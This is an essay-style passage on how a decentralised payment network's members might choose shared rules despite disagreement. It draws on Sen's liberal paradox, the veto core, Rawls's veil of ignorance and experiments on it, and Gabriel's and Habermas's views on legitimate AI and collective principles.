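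Rough consensus suits technical choices where an objection can prove right or wrong and people can appeal to someone outside the dispute. The TLS dispute was partly about how much risk to accept for simplicity, which no test can settle. The proposal at least accommodated both sides. It labelled the simpler version to show that the IETF makes no statement about its suitability, while the hybrid version had a separate recommendation.

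### Separate agreements for separate groups

If no single agreement represents people well, they could form groups with separate agreements. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the groups and their agreements at the same time. Each person rates how well every option serves each value, weights each value, and sets limits on how far they will move from these ratings and weights. A software agent then represents each person.

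In each of many rounds, an agent links to others whose ratings and weights are close enough to its own to fall within both agents' limits. It moves a little towards them, while a second adjustment, which shrinks over time, moves it back towards its person's original position. Two agents that drift too far apart lose their link. The network eventually splits into groups, and each group settles on one set of ratings and weights. No central computer has to collect everyone's values, although linked agents do share their positions with each other.

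The result minimises the group's total loss. A person's loss on each rating is the change divided by one minus the weight of the value concerned, then squared. A one-point change produces a loss of (1/0.4)² = 6.25 if the value has a weight of 0.6, but only (1/0.8)², or about 1.56, if its weight is 0.2, so people give up less on what matters most to them.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two sets of survey data. One covered 876 people who had judged six energy policies for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân in 2020, and the other covered attitudes to religion, divorce and same-sex parents in 36 European countries. The researchers set the limits according to how much the participants, or countries, differed from one another.

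| Limit on differences | Groups of Dutch participants | Groups of countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Median | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | 1 | Not tested |

With eight groups, the average distance between the weights of two people in the same group was 0.08, compared with 0.25 with everyone in one group. The groups' priorities differed so much that one ranked the plan to become the country's supplier of sustainable energy first and another ranked it last. The countries split into a more religious group, mostly in eastern Europe but including Italy and Portugal, and a less religious one, mostly in western Europe.

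The researchers also compared the method with an earlier one that finds a single agreement for everybody. When the earlier method minimised the total distance from people's views, some Dutch participants were left very far from the result. When it protected the worst-off, the gaps between people narrowed, but most of them were served less well. Using several agreements instead of one improved the fit, especially for the weights.

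Some of that improvement is automatic, because many of the 45 groups had only one member and a one-member group always has perfect agreement. The researchers also chose the limits instead of asking participants, and let every agent contact every other. The tests therefore don't show how much real people would concede, or how well the method works when agents can contact only a few others.

Someone also has to decide how many groups to have. For a similar method, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) measures how well each group's priorities match its members' choices and how much the two most similar groups differ. Adding groups tends to improve the match but reduce the difference. The paper's method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in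 how much weight they give it. The clinics and shops, with their dispute over fraud checks, do not fit that assumption well.

Separate agreements suit goals that each group can pursue without the others, such as the clinics' shorter time limit for records of payments among themselves. For payments between groups, the members still need one design and a rule that can break the cycle. Agreeing on a rule would have been easier before they ranked the designs. Now that everyone knows the rankings, proposing the Borda count amounts to proposing design P.

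## Setting limits that no majority may cross

The Borda count would give the clinics design P with the current membership, but it would choose E if 21 more shops joined the example network. A clinic that has promised its patients that no outsider will see their payments needs more than a favourable count, because nobody can make a diagnosis private again once a shop has seen it.

That is one reason to treat privacy as a constraint, or fixed limit, instead of an objective. Another is that small gains add up. Suppose design E saves two cents per payment. If 20,000 customers each make 200 payments a year, the total saving is 80,000 euros a year. If privacy is only an objective, that saving is weighed against the harm to a few patients, and in a large enough network the savings could outweigh almost any harm to them.

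Nozick called such limits side constraints, and argued that they differ from objectives, even very important ones. Suppose a thief is about to publish 100 patients' payments, and the network can identify the thief only by opening the record of one innocent patient. If the objective is to expose as few patients as possible, the network should open the record. A side constraint forbids this, because it limits the network's own actions. The constraint is harder to accept as the number of patients at risk grows, and Nozick left open whether it could be broken to prevent a catastrophe.

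### The liberal paradox

Limits often take a decision away from the majority and give it to the person it concerns. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from a common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. He argues that society should let someone have pink walls at home even if most people would rather see white ones. His formal condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options. He proved that no rule can guarantee even this while also respecting unanimous preferences, if people may rank the options in any order.

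One of his examples concerns a single copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and a prude who wants nobody to read it. A privacy case can have the same structure. Suppose a budgeting website wants to publish one customer's full payment record as a lesson for its readers, and only Ann and Ben are suitable. The options are:

- a: publish only Ann's record;
- b: publish only Ben's record;
- c: publish nobody's record.

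Ann dislikes publication, but if the website must publish something, she would rather it were her record, because she thinks Ben is careless and would regret it. Her ranking is therefore c, a, b. Ben believes in openness and thinks it would do the secretive Ann more good than him, so his ranking is a, b, c.

1. The choice between a and c concerns Ann's record, so she decides. She prefers c, which rules out a.
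2. The choice between b and c concerns Ben's record, so he decides. He prefers b, which rules out c.
3. Both prefer a to b, which rules out b.

No option is left to choose, because c beats a, a beats b and b beats c. The proof also works if the two pairs have no option in common. Suppose Ann ranks four options w, x, y, z and decides between x and y, while Ben ranks them y, z, w, x and decides between z and w. Both prefer w to x and y to z, so w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, so dropping that condition, a common way round Arrow's theorem, doesn't avoid the problem.

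If Ann and Ben use their control, she refuses, he agrees, and the website publishes his record. But both would rather it published hers, so the outcome is not Pareto efficient. A network therefore cannot guarantee both that customers control their own records and that the outcome will always be Pareto efficient. The two guarantees conflict only when people care what others do with their own data, but parents, relatives and employers often do.

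Asking people how strongly they feel doesn't help. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) explains that comparing people's gains and losses offers a way round Arrow's result but not round this one. Ann has a claim to decide about her record because it is hers, however much Ben wants to see it.

Sen's solution was to limit the unanimity principle. Ann may prefer a to b and still think that Ben's record is his own business. If she asks the network not to count her preference, the preference for a over b no longer counts as unanimous, and b stands. Sen proved that one person who does this is enough, a result that Suzumura (2007) reconstructs in the collection *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. But the network may have no such person, and both Ann and Ben still prefer a to b.

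### Rights that people can waive

Gibbard, who also proved the theorem about tactical voting, argued in 1974 that people should be able to give up a right when using it would backfire. He appealed to a tradition in which a person's rights are theirs "to use or bargain away". If Ann rejects a in favour of c, Ben can reject c in favour of b, which Ann likes less than a, so under Gibbard's rule she waives her right to reject a. Ben has no reason to waive his right, because the option he rejects is his last choice. His right rules out c and their shared preference for a over b rules out b. That leaves a, so the website publishes Ann's record. Gibbard proved that a rule of this kind can always respect both unanimous preferences and the rights that people have not waived.

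His solution depends on people waiving a right even if using it might only leave them as well off as before. Jerry Kelly thought they should waive it only if they might end up worse off, which seems more reasonable. But Suzumura proved that no rule can then work for all rankings. In his counterexample, one person wants to match the other, who wants to be different. One of them always has a reason to change, and neither risks ending up worse off by changing, so together they rule out every outcome.

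To waive a right wisely, Ann also has to know how Ben ranks the options and what he will do next. This way of protecting privacy therefore works only if people learn one another's views on private matters.

Ann and Ben could agree that she will publish her record and he will keep his private. But once Ben has kept his side, Ann would be better off breaking hers, since she most wants neither record published. Someone would have to force her to publish. Alon Harel and Shmuel Nitzan proposed that people trade the rights themselves, so that Ann would decide about Ben's record and Ben about hers. This leads to the same outcome, but Suzumura objects that it is paternalistic, because each would control the other's private life according to their own preferences.

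Waivers are even more doubtful when money is involved. If shops gave a discount to customers who published their payments, people with little money would have the most reason to accept, and those who refused might seem to have something to hide. The network could forbid such waivers, much as workplace safety laws often stop employees from signing away their protection. This would take away some of Ann's control over her data in order to protect the rest.

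### Rights as choices in a game

In a 1992 paper reprinted in Suzumura's collection, Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura argue that Sen misdescribed rights. They imagine a conformist and a non-conformist who each choose a white or blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. The conformist most wants both to wear white, but would hate to be in white beside someone in blue. He therefore plays safe and chooses blue, while the non-conformist chooses white. If the conformist has the final say between this outcome and both wearing white, then on Sen's account his right has been violated, even though he chose his shirt freely. If both people have this kind of right over their own shirts, every outcome violates somebody's right, because one of them would always rather have worn the other colour.

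The paper describes rights using a game form, which lists the players, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. A right is the freedom to take any permitted action, or a duty on others not to take forbidden ones, or both. This includes what the paper calls passive rights, which impose duties on others whatever the holder wants. For example, the state may not arrest someone without a warrant, even if that person wants it to. Similarly, a rule that no member may open a payment it takes no part in would apply whether or not the patient minded.

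On this account, rights do not contradict one another. If everybody sticks to permitted actions, some outcome follows and nobody has violated a right. But the conflict with Pareto efficiency remains. Suppose the website can now publish both records, and Ann and Ben rank the four outcomes like this:

| | Ben publishes | Ben does not publish |
|---|---|---|
| Ann publishes | Ann's 4th choice, Ben's 1st | 2nd choice of both |
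| Ann does not publish | 3rd choice of both | Ann's 1st choice, Ben's 4th |

Ann does better by not publishing and Ben does better by publishing, whatever the other does. When both choose freely, each therefore gets their third-ranked outcome, although both could have had their second. Suzumura builds the same game with two copies of the novel. This result is consistent with the 1992 paper, which predicted that the problem would persist under "virtually every plausible concept of individual rights".

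A game form can represent either the shops' or the clinics' preferred rule on fraud checks, so it does not determine which actions to permit. Suzumura treats that question as a further collective choice, in which people can care about how a decision is made as well as its result.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen accepts that his original account covered only part of liberty. Liberty involves both being in charge of a choice and being able to get what one would choose in one's private life. For example, a patient may be free to refuse to share data while every clinic in the region turns away people who refuse. In the game form, the patient has made a choice, but they still can't have both privacy and treatment. Sen thinks that neither personal liberty nor unanimous preference should always win, and that deciding which takes priority should take account of what the people concerned would endorse.

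### Settling private choices before the vote

Nozick replied to Sen that people should exercise their rights first, and that a collective ranking should cover only what those choices leave open. If he has the right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, the collective ranking should exclude outcomes in which he lives in New York. In the website case, Ann's refusal and Ben's consent settle what happens to both records. The group never has to rank a against b, so there is no cycle. Ann and Ben would both still prefer a and are free to make a deal, but the deal would be as hard to enforce as before.

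For the network, this suggests first settling the limits, then discarding the designs that break them and voting on the rest. The clinics' rule against seeing other people's payments would leave only versions of P. The shops could fairly object that the clinics had won the vote by calling their preference a right. Nozick thought people have rights before they form any association, but the members have no agreed list of such rights. Mihai Ungureanu argues that Nozick's answer to Sen contradicts Nozick's own theory of natural rights, and that Sen's framework cannot represent side constraints without more information.

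Decentralisation can also be a limit. The small services don't want to be at the mercy of a dominant operator, even one that has never cut anybody off. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a similar "republican" idea of freedom, in which people are unfree if someone has arbitrary power over them, even if that power is never used. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List argues that this freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and runs into a version of the same paradox. He adds that republicans can't easily escape the paradox by assuming that the combinations of preferences that produce it won't occur. The small services' case suggests why, since they want protection that doesn't depend on the operator's preferences.

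### When one person's data reveal another's

In practice, Ann's payment record may also reveal facts about Ben, such as the money she sends him every month, or that she paid for a test for an inherited disease he may also have. Nozick assumed that everyone can exercise their rights at the same time, but Ann cannot publish her whole record while Ben keeps those facts private.

Saari and Petron (2006) interpret Sen's cycles as showing where people's choices cause difficulties for others, rather than as describing anyone's right to choose. One of their solutions gives a person the final say only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to other people. This rule fits the inherited disease well. It must be applied carefully in the original case, where Ann's choice of c over a moves Ben from his first choice to his last, and Ben's choice of b over c does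 the same to her. If a large enough drop in someone's ranking counted as serious harm, a nosy person could take away other people's control by caring strongly about what they did. The network would do better to count the exposure of facts about someone as harm, and to ignore mere displeasure at how others live.

It could then let Ann publish whatever reveals nothing about other people and require Ben's consent for the payments between them. The disease test is harder, because it may concern her parents, siblings and children. If each of them has to consent, any one of them can stop her from talking about her own health.

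People can also expose someone without mentioning them. Suppose a clinic has announced that four of the ten people in a small drug trial fell ill. If nine of them publish their records, anyone can work out whether the tenth fell ill. The tenth person has not waived any right to privacy, but a rule that protected them completely would let one person stop the other nine from publishing. Since no single person's consent can settle this fairly, the ten may have to decide together what they will publish.

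### Collective consent

Lin Kyi and colleagues have proposed "collective consent assemblies", in which people discuss how others may use their data. If they still disagree afterwards, they need a way to combine their views. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) examine ways of doing this. Each person ranks the options and says which ones they accept. The result is a list of the options the group consents to, which may include all of them or none. The group chooses from that list later, by whatever rule it likes.

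The paper gives three reasons for leaving an option off the list.

- Too few people accept it. The group sets a threshold, such as half, and applies it to each option separately.
- It would come at a disproportionate cost to a minority. A group of people who all reject the option and rank it low enough can block it, whatever everyone else thinks.
- A clearly better option exists. If everybody accepts one option, it is hard to defend keeping another that some people reject.

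For the second reason, the paper adapts the veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in 1981. Each person has an equal share of veto power, and all the shares together are just short of what is needed to block every option. A group of s people out of n can block an option if none of them accepts it and the share of options that all of them prefer to it exceeds 1 − s/n. The veto core consists of the options that no group can block.

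Suppose the members of a network are choosing among three designs, and each member rejects only the design they rank last. Two thirds of the designs rank above that last choice, so a group of s of the n members can block its shared last choice if 2/3 is greater than 1 − s/n. The group must therefore include more than a third of the members.

| Design | Members who reject it | More than a third? | Result |
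|---|---|---|---|
| E | 40 small services | Yes | Blocked |
| D | 35 clinics and charities | Yes | Blocked |
| P | 25 shops and payment firms | No | Survives |

P is the only design left. A majority threshold would not have narrowed the choice, since 60 members accept E, 65 accept D and 75 accept P. P also remains if each member accepts only their first choice. In that case, 65 members reject P, all of whom prefer D, but they are two short of the 67 needed to block it.

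Moulin showed that this is the strongest veto groups can have in proportion to their size if at least one option must always survive. If nine clinics came to rank the designs as the shops do, 34 members would put P last, enough to block it. Only 26 would still put D last, so D would survive instead.

### Testing the veto core on real opinions

The veto core can leave unpopular options on the list, because people who dislike an option may not agree on enough better ones to block it. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend a version that compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option, rather than with everyone. This version always blocks an option that a majority rejects, but gives small groups only slightly more power than the veto core does.

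For P, that comparison is 25 members against 75. Because 25 is exactly a third of 75 and a block requires more than a third, P narrowly survives. If one clinic adopted the shops' ranking, the figures would be 26 and 74, P would be blocked, and the members would have consented to nothing.

Dong and colleagues tried several methods on five datasets. These covered people's judgements of AI answers to ethical questions, surveys from nine elections, priorities for kidney transplants, dilemmas for self-driving cars, and 600 computer-generated cases. The judgements of AI answers came from CoVal, whose participants could also mark answers as unacceptable. The table shows how often each method broke each principle.

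| Method | Kept an answer that most people rejected (of 319 cases) | Kept an answer that a minority could block (of 319) | Kept a disputed answer although everyone accepted another (of 175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 0 | 50 | 132 to 154 |
| Veto core | 52 | 0 | 132 to 154 |
| Recommended version | 0 | 0 | 132 to 154 |
| Recommended version, then removing clearly worse options | 0 | 0 | 0 |

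In all nine elections and all 60 kidney cases, the original veto core kept at least one option that fewer than half of the people accepted. In the median election, only 4% accepted the least popular option it kept.

The zeros in the table follow from how the researchers defined the methods. The more informative result is that failures were common with real opinions, not just in contrived examples. The researchers assumed that people answered honestly. For the kidney and self-driving car data, they also used people's other answers to infer which options they would accept. No one asked the people in the minority whether the result seemed fair to them.

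### What vetoes cost

Stronger vetoes can lead to deadlock. If the members doubled everyone's blocking budget, any group of 17 could block its last choice. The shops would block P, the clinics D and the small services E, and the network would have no new design. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, one deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. For much of the eighteenth century, almost every session ended without new laws.

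When nothing passes, the old rules usually stay in force, so a veto protects whatever already exists. Suppose the network's current design lets every member see all payments. A group that profits from this could keep it by blocking each replacement, and the clinics' veto over new designs would not protect their patients. The members could add the current design to the list so that others can block it too. But they would still need some way to make payments while they argued, and would probably use the current design.

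Whoever writes the list of options also has power over the result. Suppose the small services again add a slightly worse copy of D, and the clinics reject both versions. The clinics now prefer only two of the four options (50%) to the original D, but 35 members would need to prefer more than 65% of the options to block it. The clinics can still block the copy but no longer the original, so D survives alongside P. The members could agree to count near-identical designs as one option, but someone would have to judge which designs qualify.

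A veto in proportion to numbers also does little to protect a very small minority. If 200 of the 20,000 customers have HIV, that 1% could never block one design out of three, even if customers could vote. Only a fixed limit on who may see a payment would protect them, whatever the size of their group.

Fixed limits can conflict, as the members found when majorities approved three goals that no design could meet together. Prohibitions are easier to combine than guarantees. A service can obey rules against opening other people's payments and selling customers' data by doing neither. But a guarantee that every payment will arrive within ten seconds may be impossible to keep without breaking one of those rules.

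## Justifying the goals to people who disagree

Suppose the 100 members settle their limits, use the Borda count and adopt design P. A shop that wanted E can check the arithmetic and still ask why it should pay for the extra computing when it knows that 65 of the 100 members prefer D to P. The shop can see from the count why it lost, but that does not give it a reason to comply, since a correct count can still produce a plainly unfair result.

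A decision is legitimate if even those who lose have a reason to accept it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) writes that voting may lead to better decisions, lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and treats people as equals by giving each person one vote. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman prefer reasons based on how people relate to one another over reasons based on results, because relational reasons hold even when a vote does not improve the outcome. Neither kind of reason is strong in the example network, because the members knew one another's rankings before they chose the Borda count, and 20,000 customers had no vote.

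### Does a network owe anyone a justification?

One reply to the shop is that nobody made it join. If people can leave a network, perhaps it owes them only the service it promised. David Hume answered a similar argument about governments in 1748. He wrote that saying people consent to a government by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

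The reply partly answers the objections of the 100 members, but it does little to answer those of patients who cannot pay their clinic any other way, and nothing to answer those of the carer, who has no account to close.

The American philosopher John Rawls applied his principles of justice to the basic structure of society, meaning the main political, economic and social institutions that shape people's chances in life, and not directly to clubs or firms. Westerstrand (2025), in *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems*, argues that the providers of pervasive digital systems now belong to the basic structure. Algorithms affect who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence, and their makers decide what counts as fair. Journalists found that COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, overestimated the risk for black defendants. Its maker replied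 that it had used a different measure of fairness. Neither the courts nor the defendants could inspect the algorithm.

Westerstrand argues that companies belong in the basic structure, whereas others would leave them out and only regulate them. Westerstrand points out that Rawls included the family, which has no power to make laws, so an institution does not need that power to qualify. Regulators also struggle with complex systems, and large companies lobby them. Opting out is difficult too, because job seekers and defendants rarely choose whether an algorithm assesses them, and people who leave a dominant social network lose access to much of the public debate.

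The point about leaving is more convincing than the one about regulation. Regulators' failures do not show that companies would do better if they took on the duty. Part of Westerstrand's evidence that ethics and profit go together is a consulting firm's survey of executives. Westerstrand also accepts that nobody has a measure of how profound a system's effects must be, and that Rawls's theory is hard to apply outside democracies. A worldwide network would face both problems.

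Unlike a company, an ownerless network has no managers who can accept a duty. But Westerstrand quotes an observation from Rawls that fits such a network well, that fair conditions can gradually wear away even though nobody acts unfairly in any single transaction. For example, each shop might pick the cheapest operator until only two operators were left, and no shop would have done anything wrong. The members would then have to justify the shared rules that allowed this, even if nobody had to apologise for their own conduct.

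Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, starts from power instead. He studies "algorithmic intermediaries", software systems that connect people and shape their dealings, including blockchains and the fediverse. Software can make it impossible for a shop to read other people's payments, whereas a shop can break a law against reading them and risk a penalty. Lazar thinks this power needs justifying because it threatens individual liberty, people's standing as equals, and their joint control over the terms on which they live. He does not want to abolish it, since people gain too much from these systems, but he thinks it should serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures, and be held by people with the authority to use it.

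Lazar worries largely that one executive can change the rules for billions of people, but that power also makes it clear who should answer for the rules. Nobody has that power over Bitcoin. Its rules are more like a language, which Lazar says constrains everyone but can't be changed by any one person. An ownerless system therefore reduces the danger of arbitrary change, but makes it harder to find anyone who owes an explanation to the people who lose out. In the example network, the 100 members can at least give that explanation together.

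### Choosing without knowing one's place

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls proposed that fair principles are those that people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents, social position or moral beliefs. Nobody could then shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that they would choose two principles:

1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, free speech and the vote.
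2. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and if they bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

The liberties have priority, so a society that can afford them may not trade them for greater wealth.

Suppose the members must choose a design without knowing which kind of customer they will be. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 100, for how well each kind of customer would fare.

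| Customers | Share | D | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an illness to hide | 5% | 20 | 75 | 40 |
| Customers of small services | 10% | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| Other shoppers | 85% | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Average | | 59 | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Worst position | | 20 | 65 | 35 |

Rawls thought that people making such a serious choice would compare the worst position in each design, which favours P. The economist John Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick the design with the highest average, which favours E. Philosophers still dispute the equal-chance assumption. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects a version of it that Lara Buchak uses to defend a form of utilitarianism. People could also choose the design with the highest average among those that guarantee everyone a minimum. They would choose E if the minimum were 30 and P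 if it were 40.

Rawls's case for protecting the worst-off depends on how much people stand to lose. Teng, Yang and Wang read him as saying that people would protect the worst-off because it is so harmful to lose "primary goods", the rights, income and other things that anyone needs whatever their aims. A patient whose diagnosis is exposed may lose a job, while a shopper whose payment is slow usually loses only some time.

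The result also depends on who the worst-off are. Suppose some shoppers have so little money that P's higher fees reduce their score to 30, while they score 60 under E. Their position is now the worst under P, and the worst position under E is better, at 35. The clinics and shops could therefore both accept Rawls's method and still argue for different designs.

The priority of liberty could settle the choice without any scores if private payments were a basic liberty, but Rawls's lists do not include them. The clinics could argue that people cannot freely worship, join a union or seek treatment while others can see what they pay for. If so, no saving would justify D or E. The small services could answer that dependence on a few operators threatens the same freedoms. Both arguments count against E. To choose between D and P, however, the members would have to weigh one liberty against another,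 and the priority of liberty over wealth does not help with that.

A shop owner might add that they never agreed to anything behind a veil of ignorance. Ronald Dworkin made this objection in 1973, when he argued that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Rawls's defenders can accept this, because the veil is meant to show which reasons are fair. If the owner would back P without knowing that they owned a shop, that suggests their objection comes from their interests as a shop owner.

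### What people choose behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested the idea with 2,508 participants across five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. Some fields had far more trees than others, and participants expected a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest. The other three players were bots, but the researchers presented them as people in four of the five studies.

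Each participant chose whether the assistant would follow a rule of helping the players with the poorest fields or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterwards.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | 95% interval |
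|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic written game | 9.3 | 2.7 to 37.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Same game, more people | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 3 | 891 | Live game with moving figures | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.0 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | 1.4 to 16.8 |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only "A" and "B" | No clear effect | |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. For example, a ratio of 2.6 would raise the share who help from 50% to 72%. The two large studies give more precise estimates, which are much smaller than the first study's.

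The researchers then gave everyone a new field and asked which rule they would choose next time. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Rawls had predicted that people would stand by choices made behind the veil once it lifted. But the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping their rule.

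Mentions of fairness in people's explanations predicted their choices far better than their politics or attitude to risk did. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil makes people think about fairness and not just about insuring themselves. This is plausible, but people gave their explanations after choosing and may have rationalised their choices. Participants in study 4 also favoured the worst-off more often behind the veil, although they knew the other players were bots with nothing to gain or lose.

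In Nautilus, the researchers call the work "only a proof of concept" with a fairly small number of people in the United Kingdom. It also offered participants only two rules, and an older experiment shows why that matters. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students discuss four principles for distributing income, without knowing which income they would draw. Each group had to agree unanimously. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income, while 23 chose to maximise the average income with a guaranteed minimum.

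Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of Weidinger's studies with people. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the older experiment with groups of AI agents, and 29 of 33 groups chose the average with a minimum. However, agreement with the human groups varied with the model and language used. With Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, compared with 4 of 33 with American models. When the agents' instructions were in Spanish, 15 of 34 groups failed to agree, compared with 4 of 34 in English. A network could therefore change the "fair" result by changing the model or the language, so such agents cannot stand in for its customers.

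Other studies with people have had mixed results. *Decisions behind the veil* reports wide support for utilitarianism, which Rawls had expected people to reject. *Empirical research on ethical preferences* (Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2021) reviews surveys and experiments and finds that many people reject basic principles in favour of equality, and care a lot about why incomes differ. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which stating moral views behind a veil made people less selfish but pushed their ideas of fairness further apart. The veil seems better at removing self-interest than moral disagreement. If the shops and clinics tried it, they might stop defending their own budgets but still disagree about what the network owes its poorest shoppers and sickest patients.

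### Shared principles for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls put more weight on the fact that reasonable people in a free society will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. He hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which they endorse the same political principles for reasons that come from their own beliefs. Because they think the principles are right, they have a reason to keep to them even when they are strong enough to win, which is when people would break a truce.

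The members might agree in this way on two rules. Nobody may read a payment they take no part in, except after a fraud complaint, and no operator may cut off a service without giving reasons and allowing an appeal. A religious clinic could accept these rules as part of its duty of confidence, a small service because it fears domination, and a shop because customers stay with businesses they trust. The rules exclude D in its present form, because 98 uninvolved members see each payment. They also exclude E unless its operators give up both their access to payments and their freedom to cut off services at will. P could meet the rules if it added a way to read payments after a fraud complaint.

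If the shops accept the rules only because they lack the votes to stop them, the members have a truce. It can look the same as real agreement until the shops recruit 21 more members and have enough votes to stop the rules.

Rawls also asked citizens to use "public reason" when they argue about basic rights and the constitution, which means offering reasons that others could accept without sharing their religion or philosophy. A clinic could not rest its case on scripture alone, nor a shop on its own profits. The shop could argue that fraud raises prices for everyone, and the clinic could argue that exposure keeps people from seeking treatment. Both are good public reasons, but the members can still disagree about which matters more. Rawls expected reasonable people to differ on such questions and then vote.

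The method also assumes that people want fair terms and share some political ideas, such as the equality of citizens, that public reasons can be based on. Members may have enough in common if they all live in one democracy, but perhaps not if they are spread across forty countries.

Gabriel applies these ideas to AI, arguing that developers should look for principles that people can fairly endorse despite their disagreement, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even if developers found that theory, they could not convince everyone by argument, and they would be imposing their values on people who reasonably disagreed. He suggests three sources of principles, which can be combined: a worldwide overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights; the choices people would make behind a veil of ignorance; and democratic procedures.

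Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, add that instructions to make an AI system "helpful, honest and harmless" are incomplete and lack the right kind of justification, because they do not address the people the system affects. According to the MINT Lab (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov similarly argue that none of three current methods (crowdsourced judgements, training on human feedback and a written constitution) makes a model's answers legitimate when people reasonably disagree about morals.

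Gabriel acknowledges that a list of shared principles can hide disagreement. He cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found wide support for five principles, including privacy and fairness, but differences over what they meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Most of the documents came from richer countries, and companies had written the largest share. The clinics and shops have the same kind of disagreement over "privacy".

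Some parts of Gabriel's argument apply better than others to a system with no single developer. A single developer can impose values on everyone or put agreed principles into effect. No member of an ownerless network can do either alone, though the members can together impose rules on customers who have no vote. An overlapping consensus is particularly useful here, because operators who believe in a rule are more likely to keep it when nobody is watching. Gabriel cites the internet as an example when arguing for principles with worldwide support, since its shared protocols still matter in countries whose governments have changed how people use it. His democratic approach is harder to apply, because the network would first have to decide who votes.

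### Agreement in open discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Rawls's veil of ignorance lets a philosopher work out alone what everyone would accept. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he held that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Such a discussion must include everyone with something relevant to say and give them all an equal chance to speak. Participants must mean what they say and be persuaded only by the better argument.

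Habermas held that whether a rule is justified depends on whether people could agree to it. Using discussion to learn what people want is more modest.

He therefore offers no reason to favour D, P or E before the discussion. The patients and the carer would have to take part, or someone would have to present their case fully. They would probably never accept a rule that shows their payments to 98 strangers, so D would fail. The customers of small services might reject E unless they had protection against being cut off. P would pass only if the shops could accept its cost and its handling of fraud after hearing what exposure does to patients.

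In *Habermas@discourse.net* (2003), the lawyer Michael Froomkin argued that the internet's standards process came close to meeting these conditions, because anyone could take part and participants had to give reasons. But everyone affected must also be able to use that opportunity, and a carer with one free hour a week has less chance to speak than an engineer whose employer pays for the time. Westerstrand raises a similar problem with Anthropic's public consultation on rules for its chatbot, since the company still decides whom to consult and whether to listen to them again.

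Some conflicts also remain after everyone understands the arguments. Habermas accepted bargaining in such cases, as long as no party could use its greater power to dictate the terms. For example, the members might adopt P and make the clinics pay part of its extra cost. But if the shops handle most payments and can threaten to leave, they will get a better deal than their arguments justify. Someone would have to correct for that power, and the members may disagree about how much correction is fair.

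Discussion must also stop at some point. Habermas treated a majority vote as a pause in an argument that the losers can reopen later. This gives a shop that loses the vote a reason to comply for now, because it may persuade the others next year. But winning the argument next year would not help a patient whose diagnosis has already leaked.

### Accepting a rule for one's own reasons

Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher who admired Hayek, thought Rawls and Habermas demanded too much shared reasoning. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he argued that people may accept the same rule for different reasons, even if they cannot make sense of each other's. Rawls allowed such reasons, but wanted a public argument alongside them when basic matters were at stake. Gaus thought a rule could be justified without that public argument. For example, a clinic may accept P because of a religious vow,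 while a shop may accept it because data it never holds cannot leak.

For Gaus, a proposed rule is eligible if everyone has sufficient reason to prefer it to having no common rule on the matter. People then discard any eligible rule that everyone ranks below another eligible one. This is close to the Pareto test, but it also requires that nobody would do better without a rule.

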